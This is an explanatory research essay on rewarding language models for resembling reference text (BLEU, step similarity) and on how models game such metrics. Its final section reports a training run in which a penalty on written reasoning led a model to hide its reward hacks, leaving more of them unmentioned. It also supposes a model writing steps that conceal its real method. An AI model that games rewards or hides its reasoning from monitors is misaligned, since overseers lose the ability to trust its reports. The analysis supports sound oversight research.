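In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow general instructions using BLEU, which measures phrases shared with a reference, as the only reward. They first tested how often BLEU gave the higher score to the reply that users of a chatbot website preferred. With five AI-written references, BLEU matched the users' choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer reply. A large reward model trained on human preferences reached 75.6% or 77.6% (the paper gives both figures).

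They then trained three models on 5,000 instructions, most of them writing tasks. An AI judge scored the results on four benchmarks, with these averages:

| Model | Before | Imitation | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU worked almost as well as training with the reward model for the larger Qwen model, and slightly better for Llama. Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of replies without knowing which model had written them. They rated the BLEU-trained model's reply as better or tied in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

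These results are weak evidence about reasoning. Good replies to an instruction often share facts and formatting. For example, when a user asked for the world population in 2000 in English and Ukrainian, BLEU gave a higher score to the reply that stated 6.1 billion under the right headings. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may share much less. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because the same expression can take many forms. They trained mostly on writing tasks because BLEU scores had agreed well with human judgments on those tasks.

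### Gains that human raters do not confirm

Chang and colleagues note that earlier attempts to train systems on BLEU and similar metrics often made training unstable and output worse. Translation evaluations show signs of the same problem. In the 2005 Arabic evaluation, most developers of the six similar systems had tuned them to raise BLEU, and BLEU ranked five of the six above the entry that human judges liked best. In the 2025 competition, the learned metric COMET-22 ranked systems more accurately once the organizers left out those that might have trained on it or on similar metrics. This is probably because some systems had gained COMET points without a matching gain in human ratings.

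A simple model shows why this happens. Suppose a score is the sum of a solution's quality and its resemblance to the reference, and that the two vary independently and follow normal distributions. If a developer selects solutions for a high score, the share of the gain that comes from quality is

(variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of resemblance)

If quality and resemblance vary equally, half the gain in the score comes from better quality. If the standard deviation of quality is only half that of resemblance, quality accounts for only a fifth of the gain. Training tends to eliminate the worst solutions first. This reduces the variation in quality, so later gains will increasingly reflect resemblance. StepGRPO's group of four right answers is the extreme case, where none of the difference in reward comes from accuracy.

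Researchers can guard against this by testing the model on something they did not reward. Deng and colleagues rewarded similarity to a reference solution in training, then tested whether the model answered new problems correctly. Their modest gains therefore reflect more than closer copying.

### Counting the methods a model still uses

A model's accuracy doesn't show whether it has stopped using some methods. Deng and colleagues describe their model's reasoning as flexible because it plans ahead, adjusts and checks its work, but a model can do all of these while always using the same method. Chang and colleagues tested creative writing, and the model trained with BLEU scored 66.7 while the one trained with a reward model scored 67.2. These scores measure the quality of replies to different requests, so they don't show how much a model's replies to one request vary.

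Most of the data for a better test already exist, because Deng and colleagues generate 32 solutions to each competition problem. They could sort the correct ones by their decisive step, as Yang and colleagues did, and count the distinct methods before and after training. Both counts should use the same number of correct solutions, since a more accurate model would otherwise have more chances to show a second method.

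The comparison should also include a model trained only on right answers, because reinforcement learning can make a model's replies less varied even without a reference. After BLEU training, Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% of its replies with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. Similarly, after training with a reward model, 35.2% of replies began with "Sure!".

### Rewards based on criteria

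Some later work rewards steps for meeting general criteria rather than for containing particular words. *AutoRubric* (2025) argues that R1-VL's key steps are so short that scoring becomes "superficial keyword matching", and replaces them with descriptions of what correct reasoning should establish at each stage. These descriptions can still favor one method if they name its intermediate results, as olympiad marking schemes do.

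*FaithMed* (2026) comes closer to a reward that doesn't favor one method over another. It trains models to answer medical questions from evidence, and an AI judge assesses each step only on the criteria that apply to it. For example, the judge assesses how the model framed the question in its first step and, once the model has found evidence, how well it appraised that evidence. Two different searches can both earn full credit if the judge recognizes good work in each.

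Some training methods still use resemblance to a reference. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) trains models to move from looking at an image to reasoning about it in the same way as an expert model. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) tested a reward for the share of distinct words that a model's reasoning had in common with a reference. This helped somewhat, but less than rewarding the model for following a path of linked facts. According to the paper, word overlap does not check whether the connections between medical facts are logical. A path reward could also be biased if it accepts only one path, since Bänziger and colleagues found many valid chains of facts that differed from the reference.

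### The case for familiar reasoning

Familiar reasoning is useful in a model because people can check it more easily, which matters most when nobody knows the right answer in advance. Lightman and colleagues argued in 2023 that process supervision rewards a model for following reasoning that people endorse, which should also make its reasoning easier to understand. Outcome supervision, by contrast, can reward reasoning that nobody would approve of, as long as the answer is right.

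This is a strong argument for having people assess steps but a much weaker one for rewarding similarity, because a step can be easy to follow without resembling the reference. Most readers can follow 9 + 8 + ... + 1 at least as easily as 10 × 9 / 2, and the people who labeled steps for Lightman and colleagues could have approved both. The faulty 10 × 10 / 2 resembles the reference more closely than the sum does, but a careful reader would reject it.

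Humans often have not endorsed the references in these studies. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions that Deng and colleagues used, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote them as numbered steps. Rewarding similarity to them teaches the model to write like another model. A developer who wants understandable reasoning could reward it directly, by asking readers or a judge whether each step is clear and follows from what came before.

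### Changing what a model writes

Even a reward for clear, honest reasoning may change what a model writes more than what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give an example from Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. These shortcuts, or reward hacks, are ways of earning a reward without doing the task as intended. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the following changes occurred during training:

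- the model used terms related to hacking 61% less often
- features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common
- the share of hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

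This was one small run, not part of any production model, and the penalty targeted signs of cheating rather than departures from a worked solution. A similarity reward gives a model no comparable reason to hide anything, but it could still teach the model to write a valid solution that doesn't show how it found the answer. For example, a model that privately adds 9 + 8 + ... + 1 might learn to write 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 because that earns a higher reward.

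Deng and colleagues reward only the written step, so they put no direct pressure on the private reasoning. Google likewise avoids penalizing its models' reasoning. Without that pressure, the private reasoning is a better record of the model's method than the written steps are. Researchers could compare the private reasoning and the written steps before and after similarity training. If the model used methods other than the reference's as often as before in its private reasoning, while its written steps moved closer to the reference, the training would have changed the presentation more than the method.
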